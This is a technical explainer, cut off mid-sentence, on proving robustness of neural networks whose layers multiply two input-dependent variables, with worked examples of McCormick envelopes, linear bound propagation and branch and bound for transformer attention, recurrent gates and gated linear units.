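# Verifying neural networks that multiply variables: attention, LSTM and GRU gates, and GLU layers

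## Which layers multiply two variables, and what does a verifier have to prove?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this, because a set such as "all images whose pixels each differ from this photograph's by at most one brightness level" has too many members to try one by one, and an attack that finds no bad input does not prove that none exists. A verifier reasons about the whole set at once, and how hard this is depends on the arithmetic inside the network.

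Most verification methods were developed for networks whose only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. Everything else in such a network is addition and multiplication by fixed weights. Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, also multiply pairs of numbers that both change when the input changes. So do LSTMs and GRUs, two older kinds of network that read a sequence step by step.

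### The property and the margin

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, define the problem as proving that if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. For example, in one old test case, X is a range of flight situations and Y contains the turn advisories that keep two aircraft apart.

The commonest property is robustness. A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest. Take an input x₀ that the network correctly puts in class c, and let X contain every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most a radius ε. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, compress the property into one number, the margin between the correct class and its closest rival:

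h(x) = min over i ≠ c of ( f_c(x) − f_i(x) )

The network is robust at x₀ exactly when h(x) > 0 for every x in X. Verification therefore means minimising the margin h(x) over X and checking whether the minimum is positive.

A classifier with two inputs and two classes, A and B, is small enough to treat by hand. Let its scores be

f_A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

f_B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.36

At x₀ = (1, 0.5) the scores are 1.5 and 0.86, so the network answers A with a margin of 0.64. Let each input move by up to 0.3, so that x₁ ranges over [0.7, 1.3] and x₂ over [0.2, 0.8]. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.36, which is at least 0.04. Where x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU gives zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.36, which stays above 1. The smallest margin is therefore 0.04, so the property narrowly holds.

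For text, the inputs are word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) let the embeddings at chosen positions vary within a radius ε and keep the other words fixed. Repeating the proof with different values of ε gives the certified radius, the largest ε for which the verifier can prove that the answer stays the same.

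Finding the smallest margin exactly is NP-hard even for plain ReLU networks, so for large networks verifiers compute a lower bound on it instead. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, call a negative bound a false alarm when the true minimum is positive, and attribute it to the approximation of the network's nonlinear parts.

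A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it also certifies every true property, given enough time. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes has to answer "unknown", which is tolerable, unlike a false certificate. The annual verification competition reflects this in its scoring, which awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

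Even so, an unsound verifier can go unnoticed. One of the competition's benchmarks contains 200 robustness properties, at radius 1/255, for two small vision transformers of roughly 70,000 parameters each. Its designers removed the images for which an attack had found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose soundness errors. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while the next best tool proved 123. On other benchmarks, the organisers counted ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples against ACT. Its perfect score is therefore fairly weak evidence that all 200 properties are true.

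### Intervals, lines and splits

The sound method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. In the two-input example, the first ReLU lies in [0.9, 2.1] and the second in [0, 1.1]. The worst combination gives a margin of 0.9 − 1.1 − 0.36 = −0.56, so IBP cannot prove that the margin is positive. No single input produces this combination, because the first ReLU equals 0.9 only when x₁ = 0.7 and the second equals 1.1 only when x₁ = 1.3.

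Linear bound propagation, the method of the verifier CROWN and its successors, keeps the shared input in view. It encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the layer before. A linear layer is its own enclosure, so nothing is lost there; a nonlinear one needs a relaxation, that is, a larger and easier set that contains all its true behaviour. The procedure starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing each neuron by one of its two linear bounds: the lower one where the neuron's coefficient is positive, the upper one where it is negative. What remains at the input is a bound of the form h(x) ≥ A·x + c, and its minimum over the box of radius ε is

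A·x₀ − ε‖A‖₁ + c

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

In the example, the argument t = x₁ − x₂ of the second ReLU runs from −0.1 to 1.1. The straight line (11/12)(t + 0.1) meets the ReLU at both ends of that range and lies above it in between. Replacing the ReLU with this line gives a margin bound with coefficients 1/12 for x₁ and 23/12 for x₂, whose minimum over the box is −0.01. This is much better than −0.56, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove the property.

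Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem at t = 0. When t ≥ 0, the ReLU equals t, so the margin is 2x₂ − 0.36, and its minimum is 0.04. When t ≤ 0, the ReLU equals zero, so the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.36, which is at least 0.54 anywhere in the box. The margin is positive in both cases, so the property holds.

In the general procedure, as Shi, Jin and their co-authors run it, the verifier first tries plain linear bound propagation. If that fails, it keeps a pool of unsettled subproblems. It repeatedly takes one out, splits a neuron's range at a chosen point, and computes new bounds for the two resulting subproblems. A subproblem with a positive bound is settled, and any other goes back into the pool. The proof succeeds if the pool is empty before time runs out. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 still work this way, with bound propagation running on graphics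 processors.

One cut was enough because a ReLU consists of two linear pieces that meet at zero, so a verifier needs no approximation on either side of the cut. A network in which n ReLUs have an undecided sign has at most 2ⁿ combinations of signs, and for each combination the whole network is linear in its input. The number of combinations may be enormous, but it is finite, so complete verification of ReLU networks is possible in principle.

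### Where two variables meet

A weight matrix also multiplies, but its entries are known constants. If a weight is 3 and the activation y lies in [−1, 2], then 3y is a linear function of y, and linear bounds pass through it without loss. Suppose a second activation x, in [2, 4], replaces the weight. Interval arithmetic can still bound xy by multiplying the endpoints of the two intervals in all four combinations and taking the smallest and largest products, here −4 and 8. But no linear function of x and y equals xy. Shi and colleagues, who built the first verifier for transformers, called this difficulty "cross-nonlinearity" and noted that the feed-forward networks in earlier work do not have it.

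In transformers it arises first of all in attention, the operation by which each position of a sequence gathers information from the others. Fixed matrices turn the vector xᵢ at position i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines the rest as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. Written out for single numbers, this is

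sᵢⱼ = (1/√d) Σₕ qᵢₕ kⱼₕ

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

oᵢₕ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼₕ

The attention score sᵢⱼ measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j. The softmax in the second line turns the scores of each query into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Query and key both depend on the input, so every term qᵢₕkⱼₕ is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each factor when the other is fixed but not linear in both together. Every term aᵢⱼvⱼₕ is also bilinear. The factor 1/√d is a constant, so it adds no nonlinearity. The softmax adds another product because it divides one variable by another, which the transformer verifier of 2020 treats as multiplication by the reciprocal.

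Additive attention, an alternative to the dot product, avoids multiplying the query and key by feeding them through a small network, but the dot product is much faster in practice because it can use highly optimised matrix multiplication code. Switching to additive attention would remove only the first family of products, because the attention weights would still multiply the values.

Recurrent networks multiply for another reason. A gate in an LSTM is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current input xₜ and the previous output hₜ₋₁, which decides how much of some other signal gets through. With σ for the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, one step is

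fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f), and likewise iₜ and oₜ with their own weights

gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

An LSTM computes three products per unit at each time step. The forget gate fₜ multiplies the old cell value cₜ₋₁, which is the network's memory, the input gate iₜ multiplies the candidate gₜ for new content, and the output gate oₜ multiplies the tanh of the new cell value. Each cell value also feeds two nonlinear operations, the tanh in its own time step and the forget-gate product in the next. Shi and colleagues, in their work on branch and bound, point out that splitting the range of one cell value therefore changes the bounds of both operations.

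The GRU, a simplification from 2014, has two gates, zₜ and rₜ, and no separate cell:

ĥₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ ĥₜ

The GRU's update line can be rewritten as hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ (ĥₜ − hₜ₋₁), which reduces its two products per unit to one. The reset product rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ brings the total to two per unit.

The last family sits in the part of a transformer that used to be an ordinary feed-forward network. A gated linear unit, or GLU, sends the same vector x through two matrices W and V and multiplies the results. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several versions, which differ only in the function applied to the first factor:

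GLU: σ(xW) ⊙ xV

ReGLU: ReLU(xW) ⊙ xV

GEGLU: GELU(xW) ⊙ xV

SwiGLU: Swish(xW) ⊙ xV

GELU and Swish are smooth functions similar to ReLU, defined by GELU(u) = uΦ(u), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Swish(u) = uσ(u). The bilinear version, xW ⊙ xV, has no activation function. ReGLU shows why a verifier for ReLU networks does not carry over. If the verifier splits the range of one entry of xW at zero, the output is zero on the negative side, as with ReLU, but on the positive side it is the product of that entry and the matching entry of xV, which is a quadratic function of x.

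Removing the gates would spare the verifier this work but worsen the model's predictions. In Shazeer's tests, with parameters and computation held equal, GEGLU lowered the log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error on held-out text) from 1.677 to 1.633 compared with a ReLU layer. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, attribute the advantage mainly to faster training. They also note that modern large language models widely use gated linear units, especially SwiGLU, as their default feed-forward block. A verifier therefore has to handle products to be of much use for these models.

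### How many products there are

To keep the counting easy, we use a small example with a sequence of n = 4 positions (or time steps), queries, keys and values of length d = 8, and gated and recurrent layers with m = 16 hidden units.

| Operation | Scalar products | Toy size |
|---|---|---|
| Query times key, one head | n²d | 128 |
| Attention weight times value, one head | n²d | 128 |
| GLU layer, any variant | nm | 64 |
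| LSTM layer | 3nm | 192 |
| GRU layer | 2nm | 128 |

So one attention head of this size contains 256 products, not counting the softmax divisions, and one GLU layer contains 64. The number of products grows with the square of the sequence length in attention and in proportion to the length in the other layers. The models in Shazeer's experiments have 12 heads with d = 64 and a GLU width of 2,048. For a sentence of 10 tokens (words or pieces of words), each encoder layer contains 153,600 attention products and 20,480 gate products. For the 512 input tokens used in training, each encoder layer contains about 403 million attention products.

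Not all of these products multiply two variables. Suppose only one word of the toy sequence may change. In the first layer, only that word's query, key and value vary, so a score multiplies two variables only where the word attends to itself, which accounts for 8 products out of 128. The attention weights vary everywhere, because each softmax includes the changed key, but they multiply a varying value only at the changed position, which accounts for another 32 products. The first head therefore has 40 bilinear terms instead of 256. Attention mixes the changed word into every position, so from the second layer on, both factors generally vary in all 256 products.

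### The shape of xy

The graph of z = xy is a saddle, or hyperbolic paraboloid. It curves upward along the diagonal x = y, where z = x², and downward along the diagonal y = −x, where z = −x². If one factor is fixed, as it is when a variable is multiplied by a constant weight, the graph reduces to a straight line, and the verifier does not have to account for the curvature.

The second derivatives make this precise. Those with respect to x twice and y twice are both zero, and the mixed one is 1, so the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is

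[ 0 1 ]
[ 1 0 ]

The Hessian of xy has eigenvalues +1, along the line x = y, and −1, along the line x = −y. A convex function needs a Hessian without negative eigenvalues and a concave function needs one without positive eigenvalues, so xy is neither. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, and a concave function attains its minimum over a box at a corner. An optimiser can't in general rely on either property when it minimises a sum of products like those in an attention score.

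The Hessian is also the same at every point. A ReLU has all its bend at zero, where a cut can isolate it, whereas the saddle bends everywhere by the same amount. A short calculation shows what this does to splitting. Take any box, with x between l and u and y between l′ and u′, and combine the values of a function at the four corners: add those at (l, l′) and (u, u′), subtract those at (l, u′) and (u, l′). For a linear function, with or without a constant term, the result is zero. For xy it is

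ll′ + uu′ − lu′ − ul′ = (u − l)(u′ − l′)

the area of the box. Cut the box into as many smaller boxes as you like. As long as their number is finite, each piece that still has some width in both directions has a positive area, and on that piece xy is not linear. Cuts along slanted or curved lines do not help either, since the Hessian is nonzero on every piece.

Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh have the same problem, but each takes one variable, so a verifier can bound it with lines above and below its curve. The product of two variables is a surface, so its linear bounds are planes. When each variable has a lower and an upper bound, the tightest convex enclosure of that surface is the McCormick envelope, which consists of four linear inequalities.

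Splitting still helps, because halving the ranges of both factors divides the area they span by four, and the product surface's deviation from a plane shrinks by the same factor. In a ReLU network, a finite number of splits is enough to find the exact minimum of the margin, but when variables multiply, further splits generally only improve the lower bound. The number of splits a proof needs then depends on how far the true margin is above zero and how loose the initial bounds on each product are.

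## How tightly can linear constraints enclose one product?

Suppose the bounds on earlier layers imply that x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. The verifier needs linear constraints on x, y and z that hold whenever z = xy. Interval arithmetic bounds z by two constants, its lowest and highest values over these ranges, so any tighter constraints must depend on x and y.

### Four inequalities

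A value x inside its range satisfies x − l_x ≥ 0 and u_x − x ≥ 0, and y satisfies the matching pair. Two nonnegative numbers have a nonnegative product, so

(x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0

(u_x − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0

(x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0

(u_x − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0

Multiplying out the first line gives xy − l_y x − l_x y + l_x l_y ≥ 0. The only nonlinear term is xy itself. Writing z in its place, and treating the other three lines in the same way, gives two lower planes and two upper planes:

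z ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

z ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y

z ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

z ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y

These are the McCormick inequalities, which come from *Computability of global solutions to factorable nonconvex programs* (McCormick, 1976). The paper gives a procedure for bounding any problem whose functions are built from sums, products and functions of one variable, and a neural network is such a function. McCormick used the bounds to rule out regions that cannot contain the global minimum, and a branch-and-bound verifier uses them for much the same purpose.

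For x in [1, 3] and y in [−2, 2] the inequalities are

z ≥ −2x + y + 2

z ≥ 2x + 3y − 6

z ≤ 2x + y − 2

z ≤ −2x + 3y + 6

At x = 1.5 and y = 1, the true product is 1.5. Both lower planes have height 0 there, and the upper planes have heights 2 and 6, so the envelope confines z to [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives the wider range [−6, 6] at every point.

### Why no convex constraint does better

Al-Khayyal and Falk proved in *Jointly Constrained Biconvex Programming* (1983) that these planes form the tightest possible convex enclosure over a box, which can be shown by an argument about the box's corners.

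The first lower plane differs from xy by (x − l_x)(y − l_y), which is zero at every corner except (u_x, u_y). The second lower plane equals xy at every corner except (l_x, l_y). Both planes therefore equal xy at (l_x, u_y) and (u_x, l_y). The diagonal between these two corners cuts the box into two triangles, and each plane equals xy at all three vertices of a different triangle.

A convex function g that stays at or below xy on the box can't rise above the plane anywhere on the triangle. Every point of the triangle is a weighted average of the three vertices, and because g is convex, its value at that point is at most the same weighted average of its values at the vertices. Those values are at most the true products, which equal the plane's heights at the vertices, so their weighted average is at most the plane's height at the point. The same reasoning with the other diagonal covers the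 upper side.

The envelope is therefore the convex hull of the surface, the smallest convex set that contains it. It is a tetrahedron whose vertices are the four corners of the saddle. The four inequalities imply any other convex constraint on x, y and z alone that holds everywhere on the surface.

If a verifier minimises z plus a linear function of x and y, the envelope therefore gives the exact minimum over the box. In the example, z − 2y equals (x − 2)y, whose true minimum is −2, and the envelope also gives −2. Interval arithmetic bounds z and 2y separately and gets −6 − 4 = −10. For z alone, both methods give −6, because a product takes its extreme values at the corners of the box. The envelope improves on interval arithmetic only when later layers combine z with quantities that depend on the same x and y.

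### How large the error is

The gap between the surface and each plane is exactly the product from which that plane came. To compare gaps across boxes, let w_x = u_x − l_x and w_y = u_y − l_y be the widths of the ranges, and let s and t, both between 0 and 1, measure how far x and y have moved from the lower to the upper end. The higher of the two lower planes then lies below xy by

w_x w_y · min( st, (1 − s)(1 − t) )

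The smaller of two nonnegative numbers is at most the square root of their product, here √( s(1 − s) · t(1 − t) ). Since neither s(1 − s) nor t(1 − t) can exceed 1/4, the square root can't either. The error on the lower side is therefore at most

w_x w_y / 4

and it reaches this value at s = t = 1/2, the centre of the box. On the upper side the minimum is that of s(1 − t) and (1 − s)t, which has the same maximum at the same point.

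In the example, the centre is x = 2, y = 0, where the true product is 0. The widths are 2 and 4, so the formula gives an error of 2 on each side. This matches the envelope, which allows every z from −2 to 2 at that point.

In *Error bounds for monomial convexification in polynomial optimization*, Adams, Gupte and Xu (2017) call the location of the worst error a folklore result and say that few had studied such errors for other products. Their general formulas agree with the one above in the two cases that are easy to check, giving 1/4 on the unit square and 1 on [−1, 1]². In *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling*, Flamm, Eichler and colleagues (2019) needed the same bound for products in a model of linked water reservoirs. They also place the largest overestimate and underestimate at the centre, where the planes meet.

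The envelope is exact at the edges of the box, where either factor is at an end of its range. If x = l_x, then s = 0 and both minima are zero, so z must equal l_x y. In the example, setting x = 1 reduces one lower and one upper plane to y, so z must equal y, the true product. If a factor's range has zero width, as it does for the query of an unchanged word in the first attention layer, the envelope is exact everywhere.

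The worst error depends only on the widths of the two factors' ranges. A factor in [101, 103] causes the same worst error as one in [1, 3], so tightening the envelope of a single product requires narrowing the ranges. Halving one range halves the worst error. *Enhancements of Discretization Approaches for Non-Convex Mixed-Integer Quadratically Constraint Quadratic Programming* (2023) analyses a method that uses this by splitting each factor in [0, 1] into its first L binary digits and a remainder of at most 2^(−L). Only the product of the two remainders needs an envelope, so the worst error is 2^(−2L−2), or 1/256 for three digits.

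Narrower ranges also reduce running time. Maaz and Chan (2025), in *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, verify systems that jump at random between states, with probabilities that a machine learning model predicts. This requires solving optimisation problems that contain products of variables. Before solving the full problem, they compute a range for each model output from smaller problems and use these ranges to bound the variables in the products. This made finding the exact optimum up to 100 times faster than with existing solvers alone.

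### One plane on each side

Linear bound propagation has room for only one lower and one upper plane per product, so it has to pick one from each pair or mix the two. Volume is a natural measure of what this costs. On the unit square the four inequalities become

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x + y − 1, z ≤ x, z ≤ y

and the tetrahedron that they enclose has volume 1/6. If the verifier keeps only z ≥ 0 and z ≤ x, the enclosed volume is the average of x over the square, which is 1/2. The interval bounds 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 enclose a volume of 1. Dropping one plane on each side thus triples the volume, and the factor of three is the same on every box: the full envelope encloses (w_x w_y)²/6, one pair of planes (w_x w_y)²/2. In the running example the volumes are about 10.7 for the envelope, 32 for one pair of planes and 96 for the interval bounds.

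It makes no difference to the volume which lower plane the verifier keeps. The average height of a plane over a box is its height at the centre, and the two lower planes meet at the centre, both w_x w_y / 4 below the surface. Any mixture

λ · (first lower plane) + (1 − λ) · (second lower plane), with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1

passes through the same point, so it has the same average height and encloses the same volume. No other plane below the surface does better. Its height at the centre is the average of its heights at the corners (l_x, u_y) and (u_x, l_y), and at neither corner can it exceed the true product.

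For their 2020 transformer verifier, Shi and colleagues derived the best single plane on each side of the surface by minimising the volume between plane and surface. They noticed that two planes tie on each side and used the first solution. In later work on branch and bound, they pointed out that a plane can be optimal for one product without giving the best bound on the network's output, so they mixed the two planes.

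The running example shows how much the choice can matter. Mixing its two lower planes equally gives 2y − 2. The table gives the lower bounds each plane yields for two quantities a later layer might compute.

| Quantity to minimise | True minimum over the box | With −2x + y + 2 | With 2y − 2 | With 2x + 3y − 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z − 2y | −2 | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| z + 2x − y | 2 | 2 | −2 | −6 |

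All three planes enclose the same volume, but the equal mixture is exact for z − 2y and the first plane is exact for z + 2x − y. Choosing the plane with the smallest maximum error does not always work either. The first plane misses the surface by 8 at its worst corner and the equal mixture by only 4, yet the first plane is still better for z + 2x − y. The best plane depends on what the rest of the network does with z, so it cannot be chosen from the product alone.

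In each row of the table, one of the planes reaches the true minimum. For one product over a box, there is always such a plane: given any single linear quantity to minimise, some mixture of the two lower planes gives the same bound as both planes together, because the minimax theorem allows the minimum over the box and the maximum over λ to be swapped. The factor of three in volume can therefore loosen the bound only when λ is fixed or poorly chosen, not when the verifier finds the right λ for its target.

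### Sums of products

An attention score is a sum of d products, and each query or key coordinate appears in only one of them. Over a box, adding the products' separate envelopes therefore gives the exact envelope of the sum. Minimising the sum plus any linear function of the coordinates splits into d separate problems, because each product has its own two variables and these range over the box independently of the others. The envelope of each product gives the exact minimum for its problem, so the total is also exact.

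*Jointly Constrained Bilinear Programming* (Al-Khayyal, 1986) shows that the convex envelope of x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ over a box is the sum, over all i, of the higher of the two lower planes for xᵢyᵢ. *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (Boland, Dey and colleagues, 2015) gives a more general theorem, which uses a graph with a point for each variable and a line connecting the two variables in each product. If the lines form no closed loop, the separate envelopes add up to the exact convex hull, whatever the coefficients. The theorem covers the products in one attention score because they give d unconnected lines. Loops appear when a verifier combines the scores of two queries with two keys, which is one reason to relax the products of a layer together.

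Losing nothing does not mean that the enclosure is tight. The errors of the separate products add up at the centre of the box. If every query and key coordinate has a range of width w, the worst error of the score on each side is

(1/√d) · d · w²/4 = √d · w²/4

For w = 1, this error is about 0.71 when d = 8 and 2 when d = 64. The softmax then exponentiates the score, so an error of 2 changes the exponential by a factor of about 7.4. If the box is the verifier's only information, no convex constraint on the query, the key and the score can reduce the error in the score.

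### What the box leaves out

The avoidable loss comes from the box. Queries and keys are functions of the same input, and many points of the box therefore correspond to no input. Suppose that in the running example a single input r in [−1, 1] determines both factors, with x = 2 + r and y = 2r. Their ranges are still [1, 3] and [−2, 2], but the corner x = 3, y = −2, where the product is −6, would require r = 1 and r = −1 at the same time. The true product is 4r + 2r², which never falls below −2.

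The envelope stays loose even if the verifier tracks how x and y depend on r. For example, z − 2y equals 2r² for actual inputs, so its minimum is 0. But at r = 0, where x = 2 and y = 0, the envelope still allows z = −2, so the bound remains −2. The linear constraint z ≥ 2y would close this gap. It holds for every actual input, but the four inequalities do not imply it because it fails at two corners of the box. This is consistent with Al-Khayyal and Falk's theorem, which concerns constraints that must hold on the whole box.

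The correlation can also rule out the point where the error would be largest. *Enhancements of Discretization Approaches* gives an example in which one factor is a number x in [0, 1] and the other is the remainder of x after its first L binary digits. The general formula puts the largest error at x = 1/2 with the remainder at the midpoint of its range. But x = 1/2 leaves no remainder, so this combination never occurs, and the true largest error is smaller than the formula's value.

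If a verifier can confine a pair of factors to a region smaller than their box, it can in principle use a tighter envelope. *On the computation of convex envelopes for bivariate functions through KKT conditions* (Locatelli, 2016) derives the convex envelope of xy over any convex polygon. The verifier would first have to find such a polygon for each pair, and attention has n²d pairs of query and key coordinates per head.

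Even the tightest polygon around each pair of factors can miss a correlation between products. Consider a query (a, −a) and a key (b, b), where a and b vary independently in [−1, 1]. Their dot product is ab − ab = 0 for every input. The factors of each product fill the whole square [−1, 1]², so no smaller polygon can contain them. Each product's envelope has an error of 1 on each side at the centre, so the sum of the two allows any score from −2 to 2 (before the division by √d). To prove that the score is zero, the verifier needs a constraint that links the two products.

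## How do verifiers bound query-key dot products and attention-weighted sums?

To bound the output of an attention head, a verifier has to pass linear bounds through the query-key products, an exponential, a division and the weight-value products. Shi and colleagues worked out how to do this for their 2020 transformer verifier, and most later methods change only one or two of the steps.

### Scores

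Suppose the verifier already has a lower and an upper linear function of the perturbed word embeddings for every query coordinate q and key coordinate k. The extreme values of these functions over the input set give the ranges [l_q, u_q] and [l_k, u_k]. For each product, Shi and colleagues then use one fixed plane on each side:

qk ≥ l_k q + l_q k − l_q l_k

qk ≤ u_k q + l_q k − l_q u_k

The verifier bounds each product of two variables between a lower and an upper plane, each chosen from the two McCormick planes on its side. The planes' coefficients are computed directly from the variables' ranges, so bounding a product takes constant time. An earlier verifier for recurrent networks searched for its planes by gradient descent, which is too slow for the number of products in attention.

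The planes still contain q and k, so the verifier replaces each coordinate with its lower or upper linear bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient. For example, if one input r in [−1, 1] determines both factors, x = 2 + r and y = 2r, then the lower plane −2x + y + 2 becomes −2 and the upper plane 2x + y − 2 becomes 2 + 4r. The true product, 4r + 2r², lies between them. Adding up the bounds of all d products and dividing by √d gives one lower and one upper linear function for the score.

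With d = 64 and ranges of width 0.5, each product's envelope has an error of up to 0.5 · 0.5/4 = 0.0625 on each side, at the midpoint of the ranges. The 64 errors total at most 4, or 0.5 after dividing by √64 = 8. A single plane has the same error at the midpoint, but at the corner farthest from where it touches the surface, it misses each product by 0.25, which makes 16 for the sum and 2 for the score.

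Linear bound propagation keeps only one of the two planes because the better lower bound at each point is the higher of the two, and the higher of two linear functions is not generally linear. A sum of 64 such bounds is the highest of up to 2⁶⁴ linear functions, one for each way of picking a plane per product, and every later layer multiplies the number of combinations. A linear program can include both planes as separate constraints without listing the combinations, but the verifier would then have to solve an optimisation problem for every bound it needs, whereas linear bound propagation only multiplies matrices.

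### From scores to the head's output

The exponential is convex, so for a score s in the range [l, u], the chord between the endpoints of its graph lies above it and every tangent lies below it. Shi and colleagues use the tangent at the midpoint of the range where they can, but the lower bound must stay positive. This is because the softmax divides by a sum of exponentials, and the reciprocal of that sum has a finite upper bound only if the sum's lower bound is positive. The tangent at a point p is e^p (s − p + 1), which is positive at s = l only if p < l + 1. They therefore use the tangent at about l + 0.99 when the midpoint is higher than that, which happens when the range is wider than 1.98. At s = l, the value of this tangent is only 2.7% of the exponential's.

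The reciprocal is also convex on positive numbers, so a chord bounds it from above and a tangent bounds it from below. The softmax weight is the product of one exponential and this reciprocal, so the planes that bound products apply again. Bounding the quotient x/y directly would be harder. A plane lies below xy on a box if it does so at the four corners, but x/y curves in y, so its smallest distance from a plane can fall partway along an edge.

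Splitting the division into two steps loosens the bounds, because the numerator is also one of the terms in the denominator. Suppose a head attends to two positions whose scores both range over [−0.5, 0.5]. Each weight then lies between 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27 and e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73. Each exponential lies between 0.61 and 1.65, and their sum between 1.21 and 3.30. Interval arithmetic divides the largest numerator by the smallest denominator, which gives an upper bound of e/2 ≈ 1.36. The chords, tangents and planes just described preserve part of the connection between numerator and denominator, but they still give 1.24, even though no softmax weight can exceed 1.

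In the last step, the verifier bounds each product of an attention weight and a value with the same planes and sums the results over all positions, so the errors add up over the sequence length rather than the head dimension. With ten positions, weights whose ranges have width 0.2, and values whose ranges have width 1, the products alone add an error of up to 10 · 0.2/4 = 0.5 on each side.

Transformers also divide outside the attention head, in layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the squares of the entries' distances from the mean, and when such a distance can have either sign, the linear lower bound on its square is zero. The lower bound on the standard deviation can then be tiny, which makes the upper bound on the quotient huge. Shi and colleagues removed this division from their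 models, which helped more than most refinements of the bounds. They tested one-layer classifiers of Yelp reviews, perturbing one word's embedding in Euclidean distance, and compared the certified radius with the distance to the nearest word that flips the answer. The radius averaged 48% of that distance without the division and 0.13% with it, while accuracy was 91.5% and 91.7%.

### Forward inside attention, backward elsewhere

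CROWN works backwards from the output, which takes a lot of computation in a transformer. Attention connects every position to every other, so the verifier needs a coefficient matrix for each pair of positions and each pair of sub-layers. With n positions and m sub-layers, the number of matrices is proportional to m²n².

A forward pass instead writes every neuron's bounds as linear functions of the perturbed embeddings alone, which requires a number of matrices proportional to mn. Its bounds are looser because it fixes each neuron's bounds before accounting for how later layers combine the neurons. Suppose a neuron u lies between L and U, two neurons p and q both copy it, and the output is p − q. A forward pass bounds the output between L − U and U − L. A backward pass adds up the coefficients of u, which gives 1 − 1 = 0, so both of its bounds on the output are zero.

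Shi and colleagues propagate bounds forward only inside the attention layers and backward through everything else. When a backward pass reaches an attention layer, it substitutes the stored forward bounds, which gives bounds directly in terms of the input. Coefficient matrices then don't have to connect different positions, and the total falls by a factor of n, to about m²n. They tested the three schemes on small sentiment classifiers for Yelp reviews and for sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The table gives average certified radii in Euclidean distance for one perturbed word.

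| Scheme | Yelp radius | Yelp seconds | SST radius | SST seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 | 0.366 | 12.6 |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 | 0.439 | 178.8 |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 | 0.439 | 24.3 |

The combined scheme is five to seven times faster than the backward scheme, and its bounds are almost as tight. But the speedup depends on only a few words being perturbed, because the forward matrices grow with the number of perturbed embeddings.

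### Tuning the planes to the final bound

In their work on branch and bound, Shi and colleagues replace the fixed planes of 2020 with adjustable mixtures. For x in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], the lower plane becomes

xy ≥ (λ l_y + (1 − λ) u_y) x + (λ l_x + (1 − λ) u_x) y − λ l_x l_y − (1 − λ) u_x u_y

and the upper plane, with its own weight μ,

xy ≤ (μ u_y + (1 − μ) l_y) x + (μ l_x + (1 − μ) u_x) y − μ l_x u_y − (1 − μ) u_x l_y

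Setting λ = μ = 1 recovers the 2020 planes. A mixture of two planes that lie below the surface also lies below it, so every λ between 0 and 1 is sound, and so is every μ on the upper side. The verifier can therefore tune the weights by gradient ascent. It computes the lower bound on the margin, takes its gradient with respect to all the weights, moves them a little in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. It can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. For a single product, some λ always gives as tight a bound as both planes together. In a network, the search has to choose weights for all products at once and is not guaranteed to find the best ones. Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, use a similar gradient search over a family of sound linear bounds for quadratic assignments in ordinary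 programs.

Liu and colleagues arrive at the same planes from a different direction in their tool BuFFeT. If L₁ and L₂ are the two lower planes, the higher of them is

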